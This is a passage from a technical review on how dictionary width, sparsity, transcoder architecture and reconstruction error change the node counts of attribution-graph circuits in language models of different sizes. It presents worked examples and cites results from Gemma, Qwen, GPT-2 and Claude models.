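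Absorption also occurs in dictionaries for real language models. In a dictionary with about 16,000 features for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that appeared to mean "starts with S". It did not fire on the word "short", although the model could spell that word. A feature for the word "short" fired instead. This feature was only about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the general feature was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of first-letter information. Ablating the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. Ablation had no significant effect when they first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction.

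Absorption was more frequent in the wider and sparser dictionaries they tested for this model, which had about 16,000 or 65,000 features per layer. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases in which the general feature is inactive and one specific feature has a far larger effect than any other. It also does not work beyond layer 17, because by then attention has moved the first-letter information to another token position.

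Dorrell derives both splitting and absorption from a single condition: in an optimal dictionary, no feature can be active only when another one is. A "labrador" feature alongside a "dog" feature would violate this condition, since every labrador is a dog. The dictionary can satisfy it by having a separate feature for each breed (splitting), or by having a "dog" feature that does not activate for labradors (absorption). In a GPT-2 dictionary, none of about 14 million feature pairs checked violated the condition on the kind of text used for training. Some pairs did violate it on code and on French or German text, and these were mostly hierarchical. The lack of general features above specific ones is therefore poor evidence that the model itself has no such hierarchy.

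How absorption affects the feature count depends on how many prompts a circuit covers. On the single word "short", the first-letter circuit contains the "short" feature instead of the "starts with S" feature, so the count stays at one. Over many words, the circuit contains the "starts with S" feature plus every specific feature that has absorbed part of its role. Chanin and colleagues warn that describing a behaviour may therefore take many more features than expected.

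### One prompt, the union and the consensus

A wider dictionary can raise one kind of node count while lowering another. The table below assumes one token position per prompt and no pruning. In the first two rows, the prompts fall into four equally common groups. In the third row, A alone, B alone and both are equally common. The consensus count includes features active on at least half of the prompts.

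| Change in the wider dictionary | Nodes on one prompt | Union over prompts | Consensus at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One broad feature becomes four, each active on one group | 1 → 1 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 0 |
| One broad feature becomes four, all active on every prompt | 1 → 4 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 4 |
| Features A and B become "A only", "B only" and "both" | 2 → 1 where both hold, otherwise 1 → 1 | 2 → 3 | 2 → 0 |
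| A new feature captures something that was error before, on every prompt | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

In the first row, the same split leaves the single-prompt count unchanged, quadruples the union and removes the feature from the consensus circuit. Three papers that each used one of these counts could correctly report that circuits stay the same size, grow or shrink as the dictionary gets wider, even though the model's computation is the same.

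Published dictionaries contain both exclusive and overlapping splits. In layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L", so a token can activate only one of them. By contrast, when Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes the acronym of the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features were active on the word "Digital". Each responded to the word in different cases and contexts, but only its first letter mattered for this prompt. All three strengthened the same later features, so one role in the computation added three nodes to the graph.

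Pruning does not remove this effect. In the toy graph of the previous section, a threshold of 0.8 kept three nodes: the embedding, F1 and F2. Suppose F1 splits into two overlapping features, each with half its influence and the same mix of inputs. The same threshold now keeps four nodes. If F1 and F2 instead merge into one feature that combines their inputs, the threshold keeps only two nodes. In all three versions, the kept nodes have 78% of the total influence, the replacement score is 0.60 and the completeness score is 0.78.

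These scores cannot show when splitting or merging has changed a count. Shi and colleagues similarly point out that sparse autoencoders in general can do well on common evaluations while splitting one feature of the network into several.

A feature that captures what was previously error changes the scores. If a new feature replaced the late error node in the toy graph and took all its input from the embedding, the replacement score would rise from 0.60 to 0.80. If the feature count and the replacement score both rise, the larger count may therefore reflect better coverage, although some features could also have split.

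### L0 as width grows

L0 largely determines how many nodes a graph has before pruning, so how it changes with width matters for every graph. Leask and colleagues measured L0 in eight sparse autoencoders for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, all trained with the same sparsity penalty and the same amount of data. L0 rose from 35.2 with 768 features to 43.8 with 6,144, then stayed between 42.4 and 43.9 up to 98,304 features, although reconstruction kept improving.

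The stable L0 does not mean that the dictionaries contained the same features. To compare them, the team developed stitching, a method that moves features from a wider dictionary into a narrower one and measures the effect on reconstruction. They first computed each feature's highest cosine similarity to any feature in the narrower dictionary. If it was below 0.7, adding the feature usually improved reconstruction, so they classified the feature as novel. Above 0.7, adding the feature usually made reconstruction worse because the dictionary then represented the same information twice, so they swapped these features in for their closest counterparts.

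Adding novel features raised L0, while swapping groups of similar features lowered it on average, because the wider dictionary represented the same information with fewer active features. L0 stayed roughly constant because the increase from better coverage offset the decrease from more specialised or combined features. In the first step, from 768 to 1,536 features, 657 features in the wider dictionary had no close counterpart in the narrower one, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

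Chance differences between training runs probably do not explain this turnover, because when the team compared dictionaries of equal width, 94% of features had a close counterpart. The team also repeated the stitching with two Gemma 2 2B dictionaries of about 16,000 and 33,000 features. They could again move gradually from one to the other, although the best similarity cut-off was 0.4 instead of 0.7.

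The Gemma dictionaries come from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a collection released by Google DeepMind. It includes a series for studying feature splitting, with widths that double from 16,384 to 524,288 features. The series covers the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and after layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and its dictionaries have matching sparsity coefficients. At one of these coefficients, L0 in the 9B series was about 50 at every width. The narrowest dictionaries were trained on 4 billion tokens and the others on 8 billion, so training length also varies within the series.

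The average feature's firing rate is L0 divided by width, so it falls as width grows if L0 stays constant. With an L0 of 50, the average feature fires on about one token in 330 in the narrowest dictionary and one in 10,500 in the widest. Lieberum and colleagues measured the rates and found that most features shifted towards lower frequencies, apart from a small cluster that remained active very often. A researcher would count about 50 active features on a single token at either width, but could find far more distinct features across many tokens with the wider dictionary.

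In 18L, L0 over all layers stayed roughly fixed as the dictionary grew from 300,000 to 10 million total features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, with dictionaries of 300,000 to 30 million features, L0 increased with dictionary size unless the sparsity penalty also rose. Ameisen and colleagues therefore raised the penalty with dictionary size for Haiku but not for 18L.

Because of this difference, the ratio of Haiku's L0 to 18L's would have grown with dictionary size under a constant penalty. The increase in Haiku's L0 might reflect a richer set of features left to capture, or something about how its dictionaries trained. Ameisen and colleagues do not separate these explanations, and they also lengthened training as width grew.

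### Features that no longer generalise

When features are more specific, it is harder to find a circuit shared by many prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested this with twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". A true "say 'during'" feature would be active on all twelve, but every feature that fired did so on only some of them. Features also appeared to become less general as the dictionary grew.

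The model was the same each time, so the trend with dictionary size suggests that the dictionary is at least part of the reason no shared feature appears. Without that trend, the lack of a shared feature could mean that Haiku has several separate ways of arriving at the word. But the test covers only one word, and the paper describes the trend without giving numbers for each size.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) examined how reliably features fire on texts similar to those that normally activate them. It sampled 2,500 features from each Gemma Scope dictionary before filtering. Average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 for dictionaries with about 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 for those with about a million. The decline remained after controlling for how often the features fire, so the greater number of rare features in wide dictionaries does not fully explain it.

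Even a small drop in sensitivity adds up over many prompts. Suppose a circuit includes only features that are active on all of ten similar prompts, and misses are independent across prompts. A feature with a sensitivity of 0.93 would qualify about 48% of the time, and one with 0.86 about 22%. If another feature fires whenever the original misses, the union of active features across the prompts grows as their intersection shrinks.

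*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) finds a similar pattern in TopK dictionaries for GPT-2, mainly for rare features. As width grew from 3,072 to 12,288, the sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.650 to 0.585, while that of common features fell from 0.998 to 0.956. The number of features allowed to be active also grew, so width may not be the only cause. The pattern still matters for circuits because a wide dictionary is supposed to be most useful for rare features.

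### Whether there is a correct width

If some width gave the model's true features, researchers could use it for every model and ignore the counts at other widths. Leask and colleagues call such features canonical units and require the set to be unique, complete, and made up of features that do not break down into smaller parts. Their stitching results are evidence against completeness, since narrower dictionaries lack features that wider ones have.

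To test whether the features of a wide dictionary break down further, the team trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features, with about four active for each of the 49,152 features in the original dictionary. The feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few others. Given explanations of the parts, a language model picked the matching feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

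Many of these parts resembled features in an ordinary dictionary of similar width. This suggests that wide dictionaries often contain combinations of features that narrow dictionaries keep separate, like the "blue square" in the toy example. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, and the rest may be specific to the wide dictionary. An interpretable decomposition also does not show that the model computes with the parts.

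Practical tests did not identify a best width either. When the team used a single feature to predict known properties of text in eight datasets, the relationship between width and accuracy varied by dataset. They conclude that researchers should choose the width that suits the task. That is reasonable for studying one model, but it leaves no obvious choice for comparing two. The study covered only two language models and no very large dictionaries, so it does not rule out the possibility that another method could find canonical units.

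Some splitting reflects real distinctions, such as the one between a capital and a lower-case "L", which a model may use for some tasks and ignore for others. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) tested how many distinctions a dictionary needs to preserve a model's behaviour. They trained some dictionaries to reconstruct activations in the usual way and others to preserve the model's output and its later activations. All the dictionaries had 46,080 features and were trained at the same point in GPT-2 Small.

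| Training objective | L0 at that layer | Features still in use | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct activations | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Preserve output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Dictionaries trained with the second objective preserved the model's performance slightly better with about half as many active features per token. Their features also overlapped less in direction, which Braun and colleagues take as a sign of less splitting. Many of the distinctions in the standard dictionary therefore seem unnecessary for predicting this model's output. Nominal width is also only an upper limit on the number of features in use. In this comparison, two dictionaries with the same published width differed by 11,000 in the number of features that fired at least once on a sample of 500,000 tokens.

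Dictionaries of the same width can describe two models at different levels of detail. If a large model represents more distinct things than a small one, its dictionary has to cover more of them with the same number of features. The small model's features might then be finely split while the large model's remain broad. Giving the large model a wider dictionary could correct this or overcorrect it, and the two node counts would not show which had happened.

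### The missing experiment

Few published experiments vary dictionary width and measure the size of the resulting circuits. Most of the evidence concerns L0, firing rates or individual features, and the effect on circuits is inferred from these. In their main comparison of dictionary sizes, Ameisen and colleagues use replacement and completeness scores, which feature splitting can leave unchanged. Li and Subramani repeated part of their analysis of Gemma 2 2B with wider dictionaries, but they tested only one additional width, which is too few to establish the shape of the relationship between width and circuit size.

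*Gemma Scope* provides dictionaries at six widths for only one layer in each model, whereas a circuit runs through all the layers. For the residual stream, only two widths cover every layer: about 16,000 and 65,000 features for Gemma 2 2B, and about 16,000 and 131,000 for Gemma 2 9B. Attribution graphs need transcoders, which the release includes for the 2B model, but only at the narrowest width. Measuring how the node count of a complete attribution graph changes with width would therefore require training new transcoders for every layer at several widths.

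## How sparsity and architecture change the count

Two dictionaries of equal width can give the same model graphs of very different sizes. *Cross-Layer TopK* compares four cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. Each has 32,768 features per layer, and the main difference between them is the rule that decides which features are active:

- JumpReLU gives every feature its own threshold, and a penalty during training pushes the average number of active features towards a target.
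- Per-Layer TopK keeps the ten strongest features in each layer.
- Cross-Layer TopK keeps the 360 strongest features per token, whichever layers they are in.
- Cross-Layer BatchTopK shares one budget among all the tokens in a training batch. For use on single prompts, the team converts it into a fixed threshold for each feature.

| Rule | L0 over all layers | Feature nodes for ten tokens | Variance left unexplained | Replacement score | Completeness score |
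|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 4,520 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 3,600 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 3,600 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 2,890 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |

The node counts are L0 multiplied by ten, and the scores are averages over 100 prompts. Before pruning, the JumpReLU dictionary produces 56% more feature nodes than the BatchTopK one. This difference was unintended, as JumpReLU's L0 stalled above its target, while BatchTopK's fell from 360 during training to 289 with fixed thresholds.

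### What L0 determines

L0 limits how many feature nodes a graph can have. When TopK is applied to each token separately, this limit is the same for every prompt of a given length. Two models with the same total *k* then have equal raw counts by construction, however different their computations are. If they have the same *k* per layer, the counts are proportional to the number of layers. With JumpReLU, the number of active features can vary from token to token, but its average still depends on the sparsity penalty.

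The activation rule also affects which layers the nodes are in. In the last layer of Qwen3-8B, Per-Layer TopK activates ten features, while Cross-Layer TopK activates an average of 0.9. Cross-Layer TopK activates more of its features in the middle layers, with a peak of 14.4 in layer 16. JumpReLU ranges from 1.4 to 28.5 features per layer. A claim that a larger model does more of its computation in the middle layers would therefore require using the same activation rule in both models.

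Dictionaries with the same nominal width can also differ in how many usable features they have. In the JumpReLU dictionary, 41% of features had not fired in the last 8.2 million training tokens, compared with about 3% in the TopK dictionaries. That leaves roughly 19,000 working features per layer in the JumpReLU dictionary and nearly 32,000 in each TopK dictionary.

JumpReLU has the second-highest replacement score despite the worst reconstruction. *Cross-Layer TopK* attributes this to JumpReLU's larger number of active features (L0), which gives influence more paths that avoid error nodes. A higher replacement score can therefore partly reflect a higher L0.

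The same team varied L0 (the number of active features) and width separately for the Cross-Layer TopK rule. Doubling L0 reduced the unexplained variance by about 9%, and doubling the width reduced it by about 11%. Doubling L0 also doubles the raw node count, but doubling the width doesn't change it. Two researchers could therefore improve their dictionaries by similar amounts, but only the one who raised L0 would report larger graphs.

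With JumpReLU, the sparsity penalty can determine whether wider dictionaries give larger or smaller raw graphs. Ameisen and colleagues held the penalty constant across dictionary sizes for 18L but raised it with dictionary size for Claude 3.5 Haiku, where L0 fell as the dictionaries grew.

### Training sparsely or pruning later

In a joint report from August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues tested how best to combine sparsity during training with pruning afterwards. They trained transcoders for GPT-2 at several values of L0, pruned the resulting graphs at several thresholds, and compared replacement scores between graphs of the same final size.

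A moderately pruned graph from a denser dictionary scored higher than an unpruned graph of the same size from a very sparse dictionary, but pruning too heavily lowered the score. By one estimate, L0 in training should be about 5 to 10 times the number of active features wanted after pruning. To end up with 40 feature nodes per token, a researcher would train a dictionary with an L0 of 200 to 400.

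A likely reason is that a dictionary has to reconstruct everything the MLPs write, including information that doesn't affect the next token. Pruning can discard that information separately for each prompt, whereas a strict sparsity limit during training may leave out features that matter.

This makes it risky to compare models by pruning their graphs to the same size. The largest dictionaries for 18L and Haiku have L0s of 88 and 235, respectively. If the advice carries over to these models, the best pruned graphs would have about 9 to 18 features per token for 18L and 24 to 47 for Haiku. Pruning both to 20 features per token would cut the 18L graph too little and the Haiku graph too much, so a difference in their scores would partly reflect dictionary sparsity.

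The scores after pruning also depend on whether the contributions of removed features are summed before taking absolute values. Lindsey and colleagues sum them first, adding each removed feature's contribution to the error node at the same layer and position. Suppose two removed features at the same layer and position contribute +3 and −2 to the same target. Their sum adds only 1 unit to the error, but counting them separately would add 5, so the same pruned graph can have two different replacement scores.

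The team repeated the comparison of dictionaries on Llama 3.2 1B and found similar relations between reconstruction error, L0 and replacement score. In both models, lower error generally went with a higher replacement score, cross-layer transcoders outperformed per-layer ones, and the choice between ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK made little difference. This is encouraging for comparisons across sizes because it suggests that the same trade-offs apply. A given L0 may still have different effects in the two models, since two curves can have the same shape but different heights. The evidence also covers only models up to about one billion parameters.

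Skip transcoders were an exception to the link between reconstruction error and replacement score. They add a linear connection from the MLP's input to its output, which can carry information without activating any feature. In GPT-2, this connection lowered reconstruction error at a given L0 but did not improve the replacement score. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that it also passes on errors from earlier layers. In Llama, skip connections gave per-layer transcoders some advantage, so the ranking of architectures may change between models.

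Training for the model's final output did not help either. Fine-tuning a skip transcoder for GPT-2 this way reduced the divergence between the replacement model's predictions and the original's from 0.33 to 0.20. Unexplained variance barely changed, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. Two dictionaries that reproduce a model's predictions equally well could still produce graphs that are not equally complete.

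### How cross-layer transcoders shorten chains

Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer and per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features. On one prompt, the mean path length was 2.3 steps in the cross-layer graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. On another, the replacement score was 0.61 for the cross-layer graph and 0.37 for the per-layer graph. Across many prompts, switching to cross-layer transcoders improved the average replacement and completeness scores more than any other change of method they tried.

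One per-layer graph has a seven-step path of Copenhagen features because a per-layer feature can write only to its own layer, so each layer that amplifies the signal needs its own feature. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes this as rediscovering separate versions of a feature, and *CLT-Forge* identifies such duplicates as one reason graphs grow to hundreds of nodes. The cross-layer transcoder represents the whole chain with features in layer 1, which write directly to the later layers.

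The choice between per-layer and cross-layer transcoders matters most for deeper models. Qwen-3 0.6B has 28 layers and Qwen-3 14B has 40. Suppose both compute one signal and then amplify it in half of their layers. Per-layer transcoders could give 14 nodes for the small model and 20 for the large one, while a cross-layer transcoder could give one node for each. The larger model's circuit would appear 43% larger with per-layer transcoders and the same size with a cross-layer transcoder.

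Dictionaries of equal width also have different parameter counts in the two architectures. In 18L, where 17 layers have MLPs, a cross-layer feature has one encoder vector and an average of nine decoder vectors, while a per-layer feature has one of each, so the cross-layer dictionary has about five times as many parameters. The extra parameters cannot fully explain its better scores, because Lindsey and colleagues found an advantage in GPT-2 at equal parameter counts, though not a dramatic one.

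The average number of decoders per feature in a cross-layer transcoder grows with the model's depth. It would be 18.5 in a 36-layer model, so two cross-layer dictionaries with the same number of features still differ in capacity if one model is deeper. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists the fidelity of cross-layer transcoders in large models as an open question.

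### Whether cross-layer transcoders skip real steps

Merging a chain is harmless if its layers only repeat a signal, but misleading if a middle layer computes something new from an earlier layer's result. The training loss does not distinguish between these cases, since it rewards only accurate reconstruction and few active features.

The loss may even favour skipping steps. Once an early feature is active, it can write to later layers with little added penalty, whereas a new feature in a later layer adds to L0. The penalty used by Ameisen and colleagues depends on the norm of the feature's concatenated decoder vectors. Writing equally strongly to nine layers instead of one only triples this norm, and the tanh flattens the increase further. Under the *Cross-Layer TopK* rule, larger decoder norms raise a feature's rank, making it more likely to be among the 360 selected.

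A hand-built network demonstrates the effect. It has four inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each either +1 or −1, and it detects whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* also differs from *d*. The first MLP layer has four neurons, one for each way in which a pair can differ:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

The second layer combines them in a single neuron, which is active only if both pairs differ:

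$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

The per-layer and cross-layer transcoders, trained on all 16 possible inputs with 32 features per layer, reconstructed the network's outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoders learned the network's two steps. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder used no second-layer features. Its first-layer features recognised whole combinations of inputs and wrote the outputs of both layers directly, like a lookup table. The network itself, however, needs its second-layer neuron to produce the answer. When both pairs differ, three neurons are active in two successive steps, but the cross-layer graph can have a single feature node.

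A circuit should explain how this particular network reaches its answer, and this network uses two steps, so the shorter circuit is not a valid explanation even though one layer could compute the same function. A more practical test would be to try inputs other than +1 and −1, since a lookup table might then give wrong predictions. Even if the outputs still agreed, the mechanisms could differ, just as repeated addition and long multiplication reach the same product by different steps.

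The more serious limitation is the size of the example. With only 16 inputs, 32 features are enough for a lookup table. A language model receives far too many different inputs to store this way, so its dictionary may have to keep more of the intermediate steps.

Active features concentrate in the first layer in some language model dictionaries but not in others. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in a similar way had about the same number in every layer. This is consistent with the idea that early features do work that later features would otherwise do. In the Qwen3-8B dictionaries, however, activity peaks in the middle layers, and Lindsey and colleagues observed that activity generally rises through the model until it drops sharply near the end.

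Per-layer and cross-layer architectures can also suggest different explanations of the same output. Gemma 2 2B completes a passage of the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer graph contains general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing them changes the prediction to "selling". These features also fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. The cross-layer graph has no equivalent features and links the output mainly to features in the first two layers, which suggests memorisation. The suppression result supports the per-layer explanation, but nobody knows the model's true circuit for this sentence.

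Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk in their example. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other through the later layers. The cross-layer graph does not show this interaction. When the team perturbed features, the local replacement model and the original model responded fairly similarly one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over later layers.

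One proposed remedy is to penalise the decoder vectors for each layer separately, so that writing to nine layers carries about nine times the penalty of writing to one. In an informal trial with Qwen-3, this hardly changed the distribution of active features over the layers.

Per-layer transcoders may overcount nodes by counting one repeated signal many times, while cross-layer transcoders may undercount them by omitting intermediate results that the model uses. If larger models have more intermediate steps than small ones, a cross-layer transcoder could hide the growth that a researcher wants to measure.

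### Attention features as additional nodes

The graphs discussed so far treat attention as fixed, but some newer ones include it. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced Lorsa, which replaces attention layers with many sparsely active units that move information between positions. The researchers combined Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer transformer and recovered a circuit that repeats whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, although the model was too limited to show much else.

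OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, has since built what it calls complete replacement models, with sparse features for both attention and MLPs. Neuronpedia users can now generate graphs that include both kinds of feature for Qwen3-1.7B, according to Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. The attention features appear as triangles beside the round transcoder nodes.

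*Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, from Neuronpedia, uses a dictionary labeled as having about 16,000 attention features and a *k* of 64 per layer. A ten-token prompt can therefore add up to 640 nodes per layer before pruning. Paths also become longer, because a connection between two tokens that was a single edge can now pass through an attention feature. The replacement score might fall even as the graph explains more, since frozen attention is exact but a learned replacement introduces reconstruction errors.

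The node count leaves out some of the new information. To explain why an attention feature attends to a particular position, the tool lists pairs of features, one from the attending position and one from the attended position. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 possible pairs. The listed pairs appear in a side panel, so two graphs with the same number of nodes can differ greatly in how much they explain.

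Other designs avoid adding nodes. One article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes recording how much each attention head contributed to an edge. Another proposes replacing each MLP with a set of simple linear transforms, only some of which are active at a time, and labeling each edge with the transforms that carried it. Parts of the computation that a transcoder represents as nodes would then become labels on edges, and the node count could fall without any change in the model.

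### Which graphs remain comparable

Node counts are not comparable between graphs made with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders, even at equal width, because a node can stand for one layer's contribution in a per-layer graph and a whole chain of contributions in a cross-layer graph. Node counts are also not comparable when only one of the graphs includes attention features. Counting only the MLP features does not fully solve this, because attention features still account for some of the influence, which changes which MLP features remain after pruning.

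Differences in L0 or activation rule are less fundamental, because the nodes still represent the same kind of thing. Researchers can train several dictionaries for each model and check whether the result holds across them.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, had only one dictionary for each of four Qwen-3 models. Every transcoder had 163,840 features per layer, but those for the 0.6B and 14B models were sparser than those for the 4B and 8B models, which the team notes as a possible confounder. In one test, they removed the ten features that recurred most often in the circuits for extracting facts from a conversation. This lowered the probability of the model's output by 0.22 more than removing random features did in the 8B model, and by 0.35 more in the 14B model. The 14B model may rely more heavily on a few features. But its dictionary is also sparser,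 so each active feature may carry more of the computation, and removing ten could have a larger effect even if the two models worked in the same way.

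## Replacement error and what it hides in larger models

A sparser dictionary usually leaves more of a model's activations unexplained, and error nodes stand in for what is missing. Because these nodes have no inputs, each one can hide any number of earlier steps. If dictionaries for larger models miss more of the activations, a node count could understate how much a circuit grows with model size.

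### How error shrinks a graph

When researchers trace a graph backwards from the output, they have to stop at every error node. The trace therefore leaves out any effect that earlier features had through those nodes, so their measured influence falls and pruning is more likely to remove them.

Suppose that features and embeddings explain 85% of every node's input and error nodes supply the rest. The share of influence that can still be traced after three steps back is 0.85³, or 61%. If they explain 75% instead, the share is 42%, so a 10-point gap at each step becomes a 19-point gap after three steps.

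How replacement error affects the node count depends on how researchers prune the graph. For example, two models might compute an answer in exactly the same way, through several steps with 20 equally important features each. Each model's graph also has five token embeddings and one error node per step, and researchers prune both graphs at the default threshold of 0.8. The graphs differ only in how much of each step the dictionary explains.

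| Levels of features | Features before pruning | Features kept, 85% explained | Features kept, 75% explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 25 | 23 |
| 6 | 120 | 76 | 62 |

The worse dictionary lowers the count by 8% with two levels and by 18% with six. The differences are fairly small because the threshold is a share of the total influence, which also falls when paths end sooner. A fixed cut-off doesn't fall with the total, so if researchers kept every feature with an influence of at least 0.03, the six-level graph would have 60 features with the better dictionary and 20 with the worse one.

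Pruning removes the earliest features first in all these cases, so a graph with a lot of error can make a model seem to answer in a few late steps.

Real errors are spread less evenly than in this example. Ameisen and colleagues traced a prompt that used scrambled spelling and capitals to ask for malware, which the model refused to write. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not tell what had activated the refusal features. They suggest that the dictionary did badly because the prompt was unlike typical text. A pruned graph would keep few features on those words, even though the model had evidently extracted enough information from them to refuse.

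### How error can enlarge a graph

A deeper model can have more error nodes, because the maximum is the number of layers multiplied by the number of token positions. On a ten-token prompt, the maximum is 280 for Qwen-3 0.6B, which has 28 layers, and 400 for Qwen-3 14B, which has 40. If a paper includes error nodes in its node count, the larger model can gain up to 120 nodes from its depth alone.

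Error nodes are a minority before pruning. On ten tokens, the largest 18L dictionary would produce about 880 feature nodes but at most 170 error nodes, ten for each of the 17 MLP layers. Pruning can raise the share of error nodes because each one combines everything the dictionary missed at one layer and position, so it may have a lot of influence. In the illustration above, pruning removes no error nodes.

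Combining so much in one error node also biases the node count in the other direction. If a dictionary misses 30 relevant features at one position, the graph has a single error node in their place. A better dictionary could replace it with 30 feature nodes. So the total count can rise or fall as error grows, which is a good reason to report features and error nodes separately.

### Two models from Anthropic

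The best-known pair of error figures comes from the largest dictionaries that Ameisen and colleagues trained.

| | 18L | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Features in total | 10 million | 30 million |
| L0 over all layers | 88 | 235 |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Training text | pretraining data | pretraining and fine-tuning data |

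The error for Haiku is almost twice as high, although its dictionary has more features, activates more of them per token and was trained for longer. All three differences would normally reduce the error. One possible explanation is that the more capable model is harder to reconstruct.

The comparison cannot establish this, because the totals don't show how the features are distributed. 18L averages about five active features per MLP layer. Haiku would have the same average if it had 45 MLP layers, but Anthropic has not disclosed the number. The width of Haiku's residual stream is also undisclosed, so its 30 million features could be a larger or smaller expansion factor than 18L's 10 million. The training text also differs, and a mixture that includes fine-tuning data may be harder to reconstruct. Even if all of this were known, the comparison would cover only two models.

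### Larger models at a fixed L0

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI ran a better-controlled test in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They trained TopK autoencoders on a series of models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup but differed in size. They always used the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model and kept 32 features active. Larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew.

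This comparison is the strongest evidence that error grows with model size when width and L0 are equal, because it uses models from one family and the same method for each. But it covers only one layer per model and one value of L0, and it uses autoencoders, whereas attribution graphs use transcoders.

The result also has two possible explanations. Larger models may represent more things at once, so 32 active features cover less of what is present. Larger models also usually have a wider residual stream, so 32 features are a smaller fraction of its dimensions. Gao and colleagues point out that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active features (L0) approaches the number of dimensions. Holding L0 fixed therefore makes reconstruction harder for a wider model, whatever that model has learned.

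*ScopeSAE* (2026) instead scales the number of active features in proportion to the model's hidden size, in models from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Its errors show how reconstruction changes with model size under a different sparsity rule from OpenAI's, and a trend that appears under one rule could disappear under the other.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that autoencoders explained about the same share of variance in an untrained copy of Pythia-70m as in the trained model. Since the untrained copy had learned nothing about language, this suggests that error is a poor measure of how much a model knows.

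### A floor that width does not remove

Researchers might hope to remove the difference between models by giving the larger one a wider dictionary. Gao and colleagues found limits to this for GPT-4. They fitted the error as a function of the number of features *n* and the number active *k*:

$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \log k + \beta_n \log n + \gamma \log k \log n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \log k}.$$

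The first term shrinks as the dictionary gets wider. The second does not depend on *n*, so it is the error that would remain at unlimited width. With the published constants and 32 active features, the formula gives an error of 0.36 for a dictionary of one million features and 0.30 for one of 16 million. The second term accounts for 0.20 of the error in both cases. Raising the number of active features to 128 lowers the second term only to 0.18.

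Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a similar curve to Gemma 2 9B, using dictionaries for layer 20 with an L0 of about 60. Shi and colleagues give the result as

$$\text{unexplained variance} = 0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}.$$

By this formula, widening the dictionary from 16,384 to about a million features reduces the error from 31% to 22%, and the floor is 18.6%. OpenAI's formula for GPT-4 gives a floor of 18.9% at 60 active features.

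The two floors are almost the same, although GPT-4 was a far more capable model than Gemma 2 9B. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the dictionaries differ in activation rule, training data and relative depth. Shi and colleagues also stress that such constants are extrapolations beyond the measured widths and do not prove that any error is irreducible. Still, the figures don't show the floor rising steeply with model size. Larger models may be harder mainly because they need wider dictionaries to get near the floor.

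Training a dictionary that wide takes a lot of compute. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence on GPT-4 grows roughly as *n*<sup>0.65</sup>, where *n* is the dictionary's width. If compute per token is proportional to width, doubling the width roughly triples the total compute. For cross-layer transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues estimate 210 GPU-hours for a dictionary of 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B and 3,844 for one of 5 million features on Gemma 2 9B. A research group with a fixed budget will probably get a worse dictionary for its larger model, even if both models are equally easy to reconstruct in principle.

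### Later comparisons of error

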